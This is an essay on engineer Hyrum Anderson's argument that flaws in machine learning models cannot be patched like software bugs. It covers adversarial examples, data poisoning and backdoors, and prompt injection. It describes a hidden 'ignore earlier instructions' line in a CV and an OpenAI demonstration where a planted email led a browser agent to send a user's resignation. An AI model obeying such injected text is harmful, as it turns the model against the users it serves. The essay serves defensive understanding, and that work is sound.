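# Hyrum Anderson on why machine learning vulnerabilities persist and how organizations should manage them

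## Hyrum Anderson's work and the position he defends

Hyrum Anderson is an engineer who works on the security of machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. At Microsoft, he helped lead the company's first attempts to attack its own AI products. He and a Microsoft colleague, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, wrote a book for general readers about how such attacks work. Their field, adversarial machine learning, is the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems. Anderson readily says he is not one of its founders. He dates the early research to the mid-2000s and began working in the field around 2015.

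Anderson thinks that trained models have weaknesses nobody can fix the way a software company fixes a bug, and that most organizations using these models are not ready for someone to exploit those weaknesses. He thinks they should still adopt AI and manage the weaknesses as a continuing risk.

Anderson puts the first point more mildly than that summary does. A patch is a change that removes a known flaw from software and that the maker can send to every user. In the Security Unlocked podcast episode *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), he called patching an AI system "a really gnarly issue" but acknowledged that some remedies from research work well in some cases. He was more direct about the lack of preparation, saying in the Afternoon Cyber Tea podcast episode *AI* (2023) that even the most mature companies were still trying to work out how to approach AI security.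 Software makers have long run automatic tests on their code, and he saw no comparable habit for models. This impression came from conversations with companies and was not backed by a count.

### The book and the stop sign

*Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (Anderson and Siva Kumar, 2023), which Wiley published in May 2023, takes its title from an experiment retold in its opening chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?* The researcher Ivan Evtimov stands in Magnuson Park in Seattle, holding a stop sign and waiting for a car to pass. The sign has two odd stickers on it, which a passer-by might take for graffiti, but anyone would still read it as a stop sign. A later chapter, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, explains that the AI system classified it as a speed limit sign. The Science Museum in London exhibited the sign and later added it to its permanent collection.

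The stickers worked on a program that was running exactly as its makers had built it. Evtimov had not broken into a computer or exploited a programmer's mistake, which is the point of the title. Still, this was a demonstration by researchers and involved no criminal or crash, and a model misreading one sign does not show that a car would drive through a junction.

According to the publisher's description at O'Reilly, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* draws on hundreds of interviews with researchers, policy makers, business leaders and national security experts. It is intended for much the same groups, along with software engineers. The chapters cover AI systems that fail without an attacker, then doctored images and bad training data, and finally the difficulty of defense, the economics of securing AI and the prospect of a major incident. The authors gave the proceeds to two charities.

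O'Reilly's page for Anderson and Siva Kumar's book lists Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, as a third author, but the book's catalogue entry credits him only with the foreword.

Anderson wrote the book with Siva Kumar, so it is poor evidence of what Anderson alone thinks. Siva Kumar has said that the "snarky" subheadings are his. The interviews are better evidence. Anderson was the only guest in 2021. In 2023 he appeared with Siva Kumar, who answered the questions about corrupted training data and about why keeping a model secret does so little to protect it. Microsoft employees hosted both programs and did not press Anderson much for figures.

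Anderson told Afternoon Cyber Tea that he and his co-author wrote the book before "the ChatGPT effect", so readers need his later statements for his views on attacks against chatbots.

### Basic terms

An ML model is the trained component of a product. In the stop sign's case, the model takes in a camera image and returns a label. The ML system is the whole product, including the model, the camera, the software that handles the data, the rules for acting on a label, the access controls and the people in charge. A car that also consulted a map of junctions might stop at a sign its model had misread. An intruder who stole an engineer's password could do great damage to the system without knowing anything about the model.

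In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) favored that second possibility. He expected ordinary insecure software to be the likely way into most ML systems, and the field reminded him of codebreaking research in the 1990s, when complex mathematical attacks made for good academic papers. Anderson has spent years on mathematical attacks, yet he gives similar advice. He tells companies to begin with basic security hygiene, such as deciding where to set trust boundaries, the points where a system must check data or requests because they come from an untrusted source.

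An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known one, from the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, two photographs look to people like the same panda, but a model labels the altered one a gibbon. Anderson illustrates the idea with a picture of a bus that a model labels an ostrich after changes too small for people to notice.

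An evasion attack uses such inputs. The attacker changes what goes into a finished model, without altering the model itself, until it gives a wrong answer. For example, a fraudster might rewrite a phishing email until it gets past the filter, while keeping it convincing to the victim. Anderson also calls these "exploratory attacks". He stresses that they succeed against good models that nobody has tampered with, because a model can perform well on ordinary inputs and still make mistakes that an attacker can look for.

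Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Siva Kumar's example was Common Crawl, an enormous collection of web pages that many developers have used for training. Someone who controls a few of those pages can change their contents before a developer collects them. Siva Kumar said that Anderson and researchers from Google and Nvidia had shown that poisoning data of this kind would cost about $60. In his other example, the games software company Unity accidentally trained a model on bad data, had to discard it and build another, and lost millions of dollars. The Unity case shows that bad data can be expensive, but it isn't evidence that criminals are poisoning data, because no attacker was involved.

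Prompt injection is an attack on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in which the attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an assistant program that summarizes a person's email might read a message telling it to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. If the model obeys, the sender has taken control of it without touching the owner's computer. In October 2023 Anderson said that the people he was talking to were thinking most about two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks get a model to break out of its intended purpose.

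A red team attacks its own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Anderson told Security Unlocked that his team at Microsoft did this by asking a product's builders to describe their worst nightmare and then trying to make it happen. Afterwards, they explained how they had done it and what would fix the weakness.

Anderson also distinguishes between a risk, which is a weakness that an adversary could exploit, and a threat, which is an adversary who is actually exploiting one. In 2021 he thought the risk was everywhere but the threat was still confined to a few niches.

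### From malware detectors to Microsoft

Anderson trained in signal processing and machine learning, and in 2021 he still described himself as a relative newcomer to security. After research posts at national laboratories, he joined the security firm Mandiant. He recalls that his employers there thought data science might be useful but did not quite know what to do with him. He then moved to Endgame, another security company, where he did the work that formed his views. The Org, a website that compiles career histories, lists him as Endgame's chief scientist from 2015.

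Malware is software written to do harm, and by then some programs that detect it relied on trained models. Anderson asked what an attacker could do differently after learning that a detector used such a model. One of his answers was to use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when one succeeds, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to rewards. Here the program altered malicious files and received a reward when one got past the detector.

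He later helped to run a public contest on the same principle, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. Contestants received real malware files without the source code and won prizes for disguising them to get past a set of defensive products. This is harder than altering the panda picture, which is still a picture after a few pixels change, because a careless change to a program can stop it from running and make it useless to an attacker.

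Malware detection is also an unusual setting in which to learn about machine learning. Malware authors try to fool detectors every day because their business depends on it, and a detector's high score on last year's files is weak evidence of how well it will do on next year's. Much of Anderson's later argument extends this outlook to models whose builders never expected an opponent. It is doubtful how far the outlook extends, because a company that uses a model to forecast its own sales has far fewer adversaries than one that sells antivirus software.

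Elastic, a software company, bought Endgame, and Anderson left for Microsoft around the start of 2020. He became principal architect of Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business), which he described as a startup inside the company.

Accounts differ on who started the red team at Microsoft. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*, a staff biography from a later employer, names him as its founder. Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts* calls him a "founding member", and Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* credits him with organizing the team and overseeing its first exercises on working products as chair of its governing board. Anderson told Security Unlocked in 2021 that Siva Kumar had championed the effort inside Microsoft for several years and had led it, and that he himself had joined to help co-lead it. Siva Kumar remembers taking the idea around the company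 in 2019. The host of Afternoon Cyber Tea introduced Siva Kumar as the founder, and Anderson, who was in the conversation, did not dispute this.

The 2021 statement deserves the most weight because it is the closest to the events and Anderson had nothing to gain by giving others the credit. It is also consistent with his having played a large part in the early work. He recalled that he was the only machine learning specialist on the first exercise, where he accompanied Azure's existing red team. Its members reached something that looked like a model, he worked out how to break it, and they completed the operation. Later the team had a member who understood both machine learning and red teaming and could run a whole exercise alone.

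### Commercial interest

In 2022 Anderson moved to Robust Intelligence, a company that sold products for testing and protecting AI, and became its chief technology officer. Cisco, the networking company, acquired the firm, and The Org's *Hyrum Anderson* dates his time at Cisco from October 2024. He rose to senior director of AI and security there and has since left. By April 2026 he was cofounder and chief executive of Security Superintelligence Labs, according to his speaker biography in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the program of a meeting on research priorities.

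So for some years he has earned his living from the problem he describes. Cisco's AI Defense automatically attacks customers' models to find weaknesses and protects AI applications while they run. In 2023, Anderson told companies that they needed similar automatic checks. While at Cisco, he also claimed in the title of an article published on Splunk that general-purpose language models "Won't Protect You" and that purpose-built security AI will. His advice to adopt AI suits a seller of AI security as much as his warnings do, because a company that doesn't use AI has no need to protect it.

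Anderson's commercial interest does not make him wrong, and it counts in his favor that he held the main points of his position in 2021, before he joined Robust Intelligence, although Microsoft, his employer then, also sold AI services. The interest matters most where his evidence is weakest, as in his report that large companies are unprepared. He makes that claim as a supplier of AI security, and the companies that talk to a supplier may not be typical.

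### The internet of 1999

Anderson calls himself an optimist, first of all about the usefulness of AI, but he complains that people trust it in the wrong places. A model learns to do one thing fairly well, and its users come to rely on it, then keep relying on it in situations it wasn't trained for. In one case from the book, people who have learned to trust a robot's directions in normal conditions keep trusting them in abnormal ones. An adversary makes matters worse, because whoever can steer the model can also exploit people's trust in it.

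To explain why companies should adopt AI anyway, he and Siva Kumar compare the state of AI security to internet security in 1999. On Afternoon Cyber Tea he recalled two fifteen-year-olds of that period. Jonathan James planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, at the US Department of Defense. A Canadian who went by the name Mafiaboy knocked Amazon, CNN, eBay and Yahoo offline by flooding them with traffic. Anderson said they did it for fun. He expects attacks on AI to grow stronger from similar beginnings, and he expects defenses to grow stronger too. He thinks staying away from AI would be the same mistake as staying off the internet in 1999 because of those teenagers. He regards it as close to a law that software and its attackers develop together, and that the software becomes stronger as a result.

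The comparison is a reasonable argument for going ahead, but it is weaker as a forecast. Internet software grew safer partly because a company that learned of a hole could write a patch and send it to everyone, and Anderson himself thinks trained models do not allow this. The systems around the models can mature as he describes because they are largely ordinary software, but the models themselves would have to improve in some other way.

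## Why a flaw in a trained model cannot be patched like a software bug

Anderson made the "gnarly issue" remark when a host of Security Unlocked asked whether people had become better at breaking AI systems than at protecting them. He agreed, but said this was true of computer security in general, because an attacker has to be right only once while a defender has to be right every time. He described the difficulty of patching as an additional problem with machine learning, but the conversation moved on before he explained it.

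Suppose an ordinary program crashes whenever someone enters a name longer than 50 letters. A programmer finds the line that sets aside space for the name, adds a length check, and runs the program again with a long name. The fault was in one place, and fixing it took a line or two. A single test is good evidence that the fix works, because the check treats all long names alike.

A model's error has no such line. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions or billions of them) that together turn an input into an answer, and many of them contribute to each answer. When the model in Evtimov's demonstration mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, no single parameter caused the mistake. An engineer can adjust the parameters until the model reads that sign correctly, but the same parameters also produce the answers for every other sign, and nobody can tell from reading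 them which of those answers have changed.

### A worked example

A simple numerical example, which does not come from Anderson, illustrates the problem. A linear classifier multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the results to get a score. It labels an image "stop sign" if the score is above zero and "something else" if it is below zero. In this example, the inputs are the brightness of 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of a stop sign scores +0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

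An attacker who knows the weights now changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with a positive weight and brightening those with a negative one. That is about two and a half steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, which is hard for anyone to see. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But all the changes push the same way, and together they come to

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

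The score drops from +0.5 to −0.5 and the answer flips.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this. Changes of the same size that went up or down at random, as camera noise does, would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01 instead of 1.0. The classifier could pass thousands of tests on noisy photographs and still fail on a deliberately altered one.

An engineer would struggle to patch the classifier by adjusting its weights. Setting one weight to zero removes only 0.0001 of the attack's effect. Halving all the weights halves the effect to 0.5, but it also halves the original score to +0.25, so the altered photograph scores −0.25, which is still wrong. The classifier's resistance to the attack depends on the ratio of the score to the combined size of the weights (here 0.5 to 100), and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

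To improve the ratio, the engineer needs different weights. A classifier that reached +0.5 using only 1,000 of the pixels, with weights of the same size, would lose just 0.1 to the attack and would keep its answer. But the 9,000 pixels it does not use may contain evidence it needs to recognize other signs, in which case it would resist the attack better but be less accurate.

Modern models are not linear, so the arithmetic does not apply to them exactly, but they share the weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, reported that adversarial examples are widespread across many model designs and uses. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Anderson is one of its six authors, so it is a good guide to the technical case behind his remark, though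 it does not reflect his views alone.

One possible explanation in the survey is that image models rely on features that don't match what people see. Attacks built against one model often work on another, and several researchers have traced this to overlaps in the models' boundaries between categories. Replacing a vulnerable model with a newly trained one therefore doesn't help much either.

### Retraining on known attacks

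The obvious remedy, called adversarial training, is to include altered pictures in the training data with their correct labels. Researchers generate new altered pictures against the model as training proceeds, so that each round targets the model's current weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few defenses against evasion that have held up, and they note that stronger attacks during training produce a more resistant model.

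Such training can stop the pictures it used, and many similar ones, from fooling the model. It protects less well against attacks left out of the training. A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still be fooled by stickers. Anderson made a related point in 2021, saying that anyone who builds a defense against an attack that doesn't exist yet is guessing, and that the attacker will choose a different one.

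Unlike a software patch, generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A programmer who adds a check for long names does not expect the program to get worse at handling short ones. Vassilev and colleagues consider it an open problem to build a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a malware detector, but not for a model that few people have any reason to fool.

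More retraining does not always help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported research in which training AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) on more prompt injection attacks made them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, so its size is a poor measure of what a model trained on it will resist.

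Many other defenses have failed outright. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Florian Tramèr and co-workers defeated 13 defenses by tailoring attacks to them. Tramèr also showed that detecting an adversarial example is as hard as classifying it correctly, so adding a detector doesn't make the problem easier. New defenses often look strong because their inventors have tested them only against existing attacks. The programmer who has to handle long names has a much easier job, because the possible inputs are easy to describe and the program handles them all by the same rule.

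### Defenses with proofs

A few defenses are backed by proofs, not just tests. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. Researchers can then prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter that answer.

The linear classifier is simple enough to work out such a guarantee by hand, without the noise. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. No change shorter than 0.5 can flip the classification of the stop sign photograph, even if it comes from an attack nobody has invented yet. The attack described above has a length of 1.0, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A sticker that changed 400 pixels by 0.5 each would have a length of 10, twenty times the limit, and a person could still read the sign.

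Methods that offer real guarantees have similar limits. According to Vassilev and colleagues, smoothing typically provides a guarantee for only some test inputs. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a network's behavior over a range of inputs, began with small networks. Later tools handle larger ones, but the method still takes a lot of computation and works only with certain kinds of calculation. Text is harder still because it has no edit as slight as darkening a pixel, and adding just the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

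### Poisoned data

Poisoning is hard to undo because deleting the bad records does not change a model that has already learned from them. Their influence remains in the parameters, mixed with that of the other training data. Siva Kumar said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that a company that discovers the poisoning later must, for all practical purposes, throw the model out and build a new one.

A poisoned model can sometimes be repaired without retraining it from scratch. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues describe ways to repair a model after someone has detected a backdoor, including removing parts of the network and training it further on clean data. However, researchers have built backdoors that survive some further training, and poisoning can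 persist through the safety training that developers give language models. Without some assumption about the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. Retraining from scratch avoids the need to find the trigger if the company knows which data to leave out.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which Anderson wrote with eight others, examines how bad data might get into a training set. It looks at large image collections that exist only as lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to websites whose owners have let their domain names expire, and a stranger can buy such a name and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M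 or COYO-700M, two such collections.

In LAION-400M, 0.01 percent is about 40,000 images. To test whether such a small share could matter, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy of the data and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60 percent of the time. They had picked the 1,000 images from websites whose domain names would have cost $1,000 in total, so the $60 is the price of getting data into the collection, not the price of the attack they tested.

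On the podcast, Siva Kumar mistakenly linked the $60 to Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues discuss Common Crawl only as a possible target for another method, in which an attacker edits a page shortly before someone copies it for a dataset. Their main example of that method was Wikipedia. The researchers altered no public dataset. They also searched two collections for signs that anyone else had bought expired domain names to poison the data, and found none.

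The flaw they had found was in ordinary software, so it could be patched. They proposed that publishers list a cryptographic hash for every picture, a short code that changes if the file does, and they supplied patches that let the most popular download tool check the hashes. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted the check, but three large datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes. The check also rejects pictures that have been harmlessly resized. It protects only later downloads, so patching the tool would not repair a model that a company had already trained on poisoned pictures.

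### Instructions hidden in text

The contrast with ordinary software is perhaps clearest for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained it in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for something like a name, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by having the website send its own command separately from what the user typed, so that the database never treats the user's text as a command.

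A language model receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. Developers can make this attack harder by marking the CV as data and training the model to give their own instructions priority. But these measures depend on the model's learned behavior, and no built-in rule enforces the separation between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and tells organizations to treat it as a risk that remains after they have taken precautions.

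Vassilev and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion that March. They found that existing defenses did not fully protect against prompt injection and suggested that designers assume some attacks will succeed. They also cited a broader theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompts will bring it out. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore cannot be a perfect defense, though an attacker still has to find such a prompt, which may be difficult.

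AI developers have made similar admissions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's work on a web browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent. In one demonstration, that model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

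OpenAI trained the agent to resist newly found attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The company calls this kind of work patching, and the delivery resembles a software update, but the result is less final. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Six months later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, was still calling it an "unresolved problem".

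Newer test results are the best evidence against this pessimism. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers had no success in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that, in its safety tests of agents, Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection.

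The perfect score was for the whole system, though, including software Anthropic had added to scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. Without that software, 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded. The 129 scenarios also can't represent everything an attacker might try. Even if they were a random sample of all possible attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of slightly over 2 percent, and attackers do not choose at random.

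Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Anthropic described a 1 percent attack success rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a "meaningful risk". At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in its tests, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an attacker that kept adapting, while a check on the model's output in ordinary application code held.

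### How much of the claim survives

One could say that Anderson exaggerates the contrast between models and ordinary software, and that OpenAI is patching its models when it repeatedly finds attacks and retrains. Ordinary software is never free of bugs either. Companies publish patches month after month, and the patches sometimes break other things, but people still consider software patchable.

Engineers can correct individual failures in a trained model by retraining it, and they can block a known malicious sentence with a simple filter. But the filter will miss the same request in other words, and there are endless ways to reword it.

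By David C's account, SQL injection was known in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had pushed developers toward better habits. Developers were slow to change, but they had a complete fix available, which nobody has for adversarial examples or prompt injection. Anderson's claim holds if it means that no patch removes the whole class of flaw. That reading is consistent with the good results for Opus 5 and with his own remark that some remedies from research work well in some cases.

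Even this version is partly a judgment about current technology. David C's argument concerns language models that process instructions and data in the same way, and someone may build a useful model that separates them. In their survey, Vassilev and colleagues say only that full robustness may be mathematically impossible "without additional assumptions". For a narrow task, a designer may be able to make and enforce such assumptions.

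For now, partial defenses can still be worth the money. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing a model before release can block enough attacks that the rest are too much trouble for most attackers. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

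## Why attackers use simple methods and companies leave models unprotected

Anderson separates risk from threat because even a weakness that nobody can patch does harm only when someone exploits it. Asked on Security Unlocked in 2021 when organizations should expect regular attacks on their models, he replied that adversaries were already active in a few niches, such as fraud, security and content moderation.

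Even there, he said, attackers often didn't know or care that they were up against a model. Someone whose posts keep disappearing from a website may change the wording or the picture until one version stays up. This is an evasion attack, even if the person has never heard the term. Anderson had not seen wide use outside laboratories of algorithmic attacks, in which software systematically works out how to change an input. He thought this was probably because guessing was easier.

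Anderson expected attackers to rely less on guessing over time. As defenders block the easy guesses, attackers have more reason to use algorithmic tools, which anyone can already download. He said they would do so once those tools became the "lowest hanging fruit". He did not know whether that would take one year or five, and he thought guessing would never disappear.

This forecast is hard to disprove, because if algorithmic attacks don't appear, the reason could be that guessing still takes little effort. But the forecast assumes that attackers were guessing, which can be checked, and Anderson later helped to check it.

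### Do attackers compute gradients?

A gradient shows how much a model's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For the linear classifier in the stop sign example, the gradient is the list of 10,000 weights, and the attacker used it to decide which pixels to darken and which to brighten. Many of the best-known attacks in the research literature use gradients this way.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals do the same. The six authors included people from Meta and Norton, and Anderson had by then joined Robust Intelligence. In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) traced the idea to a July 2022 seminar, where several participants from industry had said, "Real attackers guess".

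A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning." This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims may keep quiet. In an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in August 2023, Tom Bonner of the security firm HiddenLayer said that companies were hiding serious AI hacks.

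Facebook's defenses against spam show why a laboratory attack may fail on a real product. Researchers often imagine an attacker who sends altered posts to a single model and sees at once whether each one gets through. At Facebook, a post has to pass four layers:

- **Automation:** Facebook checks whether a script or bot is responsible, which also stops people from sending thousands of trial posts in quick succession.
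- **Access:** It checks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and other illegitimate ways of getting permission to post.
- **Activity:** It checks for behavior unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting too fast.
- **Application:** It examines the content itself, for example with models that recognize nudity or hate speech.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or just wait, so the attacker learns little from each attempt. The case study describes this design but does not measure how much spam each layer stops.

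The team examined phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of well-known companies, to see what attackers do in practice. A security firm gave them records from a commercial detector that classifies pages by their appearance. In July 2022 the detector had returned uncertain results for 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most popular targets, and had referred them to human analysts. Two team members looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded were simply unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

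The 100 candidate pages relied on simple methods that don't require computing a gradient. Twenty-five restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped the logo, and some pages combined several methods. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

However, the authors could not prove how anyone had made these pages, and the paper ends by conceding that real attackers may compute gradients after all. The sample also left out the most successful attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "safe" score and never reached the analysts. Precise algorithmic attacks are the most likely to do this. The authors also picked their candidates by eye, although many gradient attacks make changes too small to see. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks can trouble a commercial detector,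 but weaker evidence that attackers use only simple tricks.

### What the contests showed

The 2021 edition of the evasion contest that Anderson helped run better illustrates the labor involved. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code without changing how the pages looked. A page succeeded only if its phishing probability fell below 10 percent on each of seven detectors. The rankings also depended on how many queries each team sent to the detectors. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

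| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, and the winners used the fewest. But they were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while one person working alone took third place in 12 days. The fourth team apparently automated its attack, which took about 31 times as many queries as the winners' but probably less human effort. Outside a contest, few attackers would spend an extra month to save 288 queries, unless the target blocked anyone who sent too many.

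The winners probably did not work for all 42 days. They made their first submission on day 31, and there is no record of what they did before that. They also said they watched the leaderboard and limited their queries to win, which a criminal would have no reason to do. According to Microsoft (2021), the phishing detectors existed only for the contest. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021) lists Anderson and Siva Kumar among the organizers, so this evidence comes from an event Anderson helped design.

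The 2020 contest, which used malware, included a round for defenders. The winning detector was designed to withstand attackers who queried it repeatedly, and it stopped 77 percent of the malware it faced. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

A company would struggle to learn from academic papers which attacks to expect, though each paper may be sound on its own terms. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Sixty-three percent tested their methods on images, and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Twenty percent experimented on real ML systems, and 27 percent did not mention economics. According to the reviewers' slides, three papers gave a cost in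 dollars, and none of those figures included labor.

### What an attack and a defense cost

Apruzzese and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who describes a possible attack should estimate the costs to both sides. The likelihood of an attack depends on what the attacker would gain and have to spend. The defender combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk, then compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure. The paper rates these quantities only as high or low, so the figures in the following examples are invented.

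Suppose a phishing page with a blurred logo costs $10 to make and gets past a detector one time in five, so each success costs $50. An algorithmic attack costs $100 per page and works four times in five, or $125 per success, so the attacker keeps blurring logos. If the detector improves until only one blurred page in 50 gets through, each success with a blurred logo costs $500 and the algorithm becomes the cheaper method, which is the change Anderson forecast.

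AI could cause the same change by making algorithmic attacks cheaper. If each page cost $20, a success would cost only $25, less than guessing originally did. But AI would presumably make blurred logos cheaper too, so falling costs alone do not determine which method attackers will choose.

Now suppose a company has a 30 percent chance each year of suffering an attack that does $1 million of damage. Its expected loss is

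0.30 × $1,000,000 = $300,000 a year

A defense that costs $150,000 a year and halves the chance of an attack saves $150,000, so it breaks even. The company comes out ahead if the defense cuts the chance by more than half.

But suppose that $800,000 of the damage falls on customers or the public. The company's own expected loss is then

0.30 × $200,000 = $60,000 a year

Even a perfect defense would not be worth $150,000 to this company, although an attack would do as much damage as before. This gap is a common argument for regulation.

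Apruzzese and colleagues give an example from the security business. An attacker gets ransomware past a malware detector, and the detector's buyer pays the ransom. The vendor loses very little because its contract usually protects it, and if not, it typically has insurance. If the customer refuses to pay and hires the vendor to help with the recovery, the vendor may make money. The vendor does risk its reputation, but that is a less direct penalty than paying the ransom.

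The arithmetic is easy once a company has a figure like the 30 percent, but surveys suggest that most companies have no basis for estimating one.

### How prepared companies are

In the abstract of a 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson wrote that "almost 90%" of corporations and government entities in a recent survey had reported that they were not equipped to protect their models.

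Anderson did not name the survey, but it was almost certainly the one in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). Siva Kumar and his colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations and reported in their introduction that 25 of them, or 89 percent, lacked the right tools. Microsoft's post announcing the 2021 contest also gave the figure as 25 out of 28. Ehrlich (2021) attributed that post to Anderson in *Microsoft and Partners Producing Competition to 'Attack' AI Security*.

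The paper's findings section has a slightly different count, 22 out of 25 (88 percent), because three government organizations did not answer satisfactorily. The discrepancy hardly matters, but the sample size does, because readers could take "almost 90%" of corporations and governments to mean many more than 28 interviews. The sample had no startups, and 22 of the organizations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it.

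Anderson and Siva Kumar surveyed more than 80 organizations for their book. Fortune reported that the vast majority had no plan for responding to data poisoning or dataset theft. Anderson and Siva Kumar thought most of the industry "would not even know it happened".

To find out why companies leave models unprotected, Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they hired through the freelancing site Upwork (*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, 2023). Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defense in place. Their training courses had covered passwords and phishing but not attacks on models. Many worked apart from their company's security staff, and some assumed those colleagues were protecting the models.

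Other interviewees described obstacles that better training would not remove. Projects left no time for defenses, and one who worked on military intelligence estimated that the necessary specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Another, who built financial models, said a bank would not accept a loss of accuracy. The sample was not meant to be representative, so it is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are.

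*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This contrast is unreliable because the sample is so small, and one of the two results for a background in machine learning had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the study is a poor guide to attitudes in 2026.

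### Ignorance or a reasonable priority

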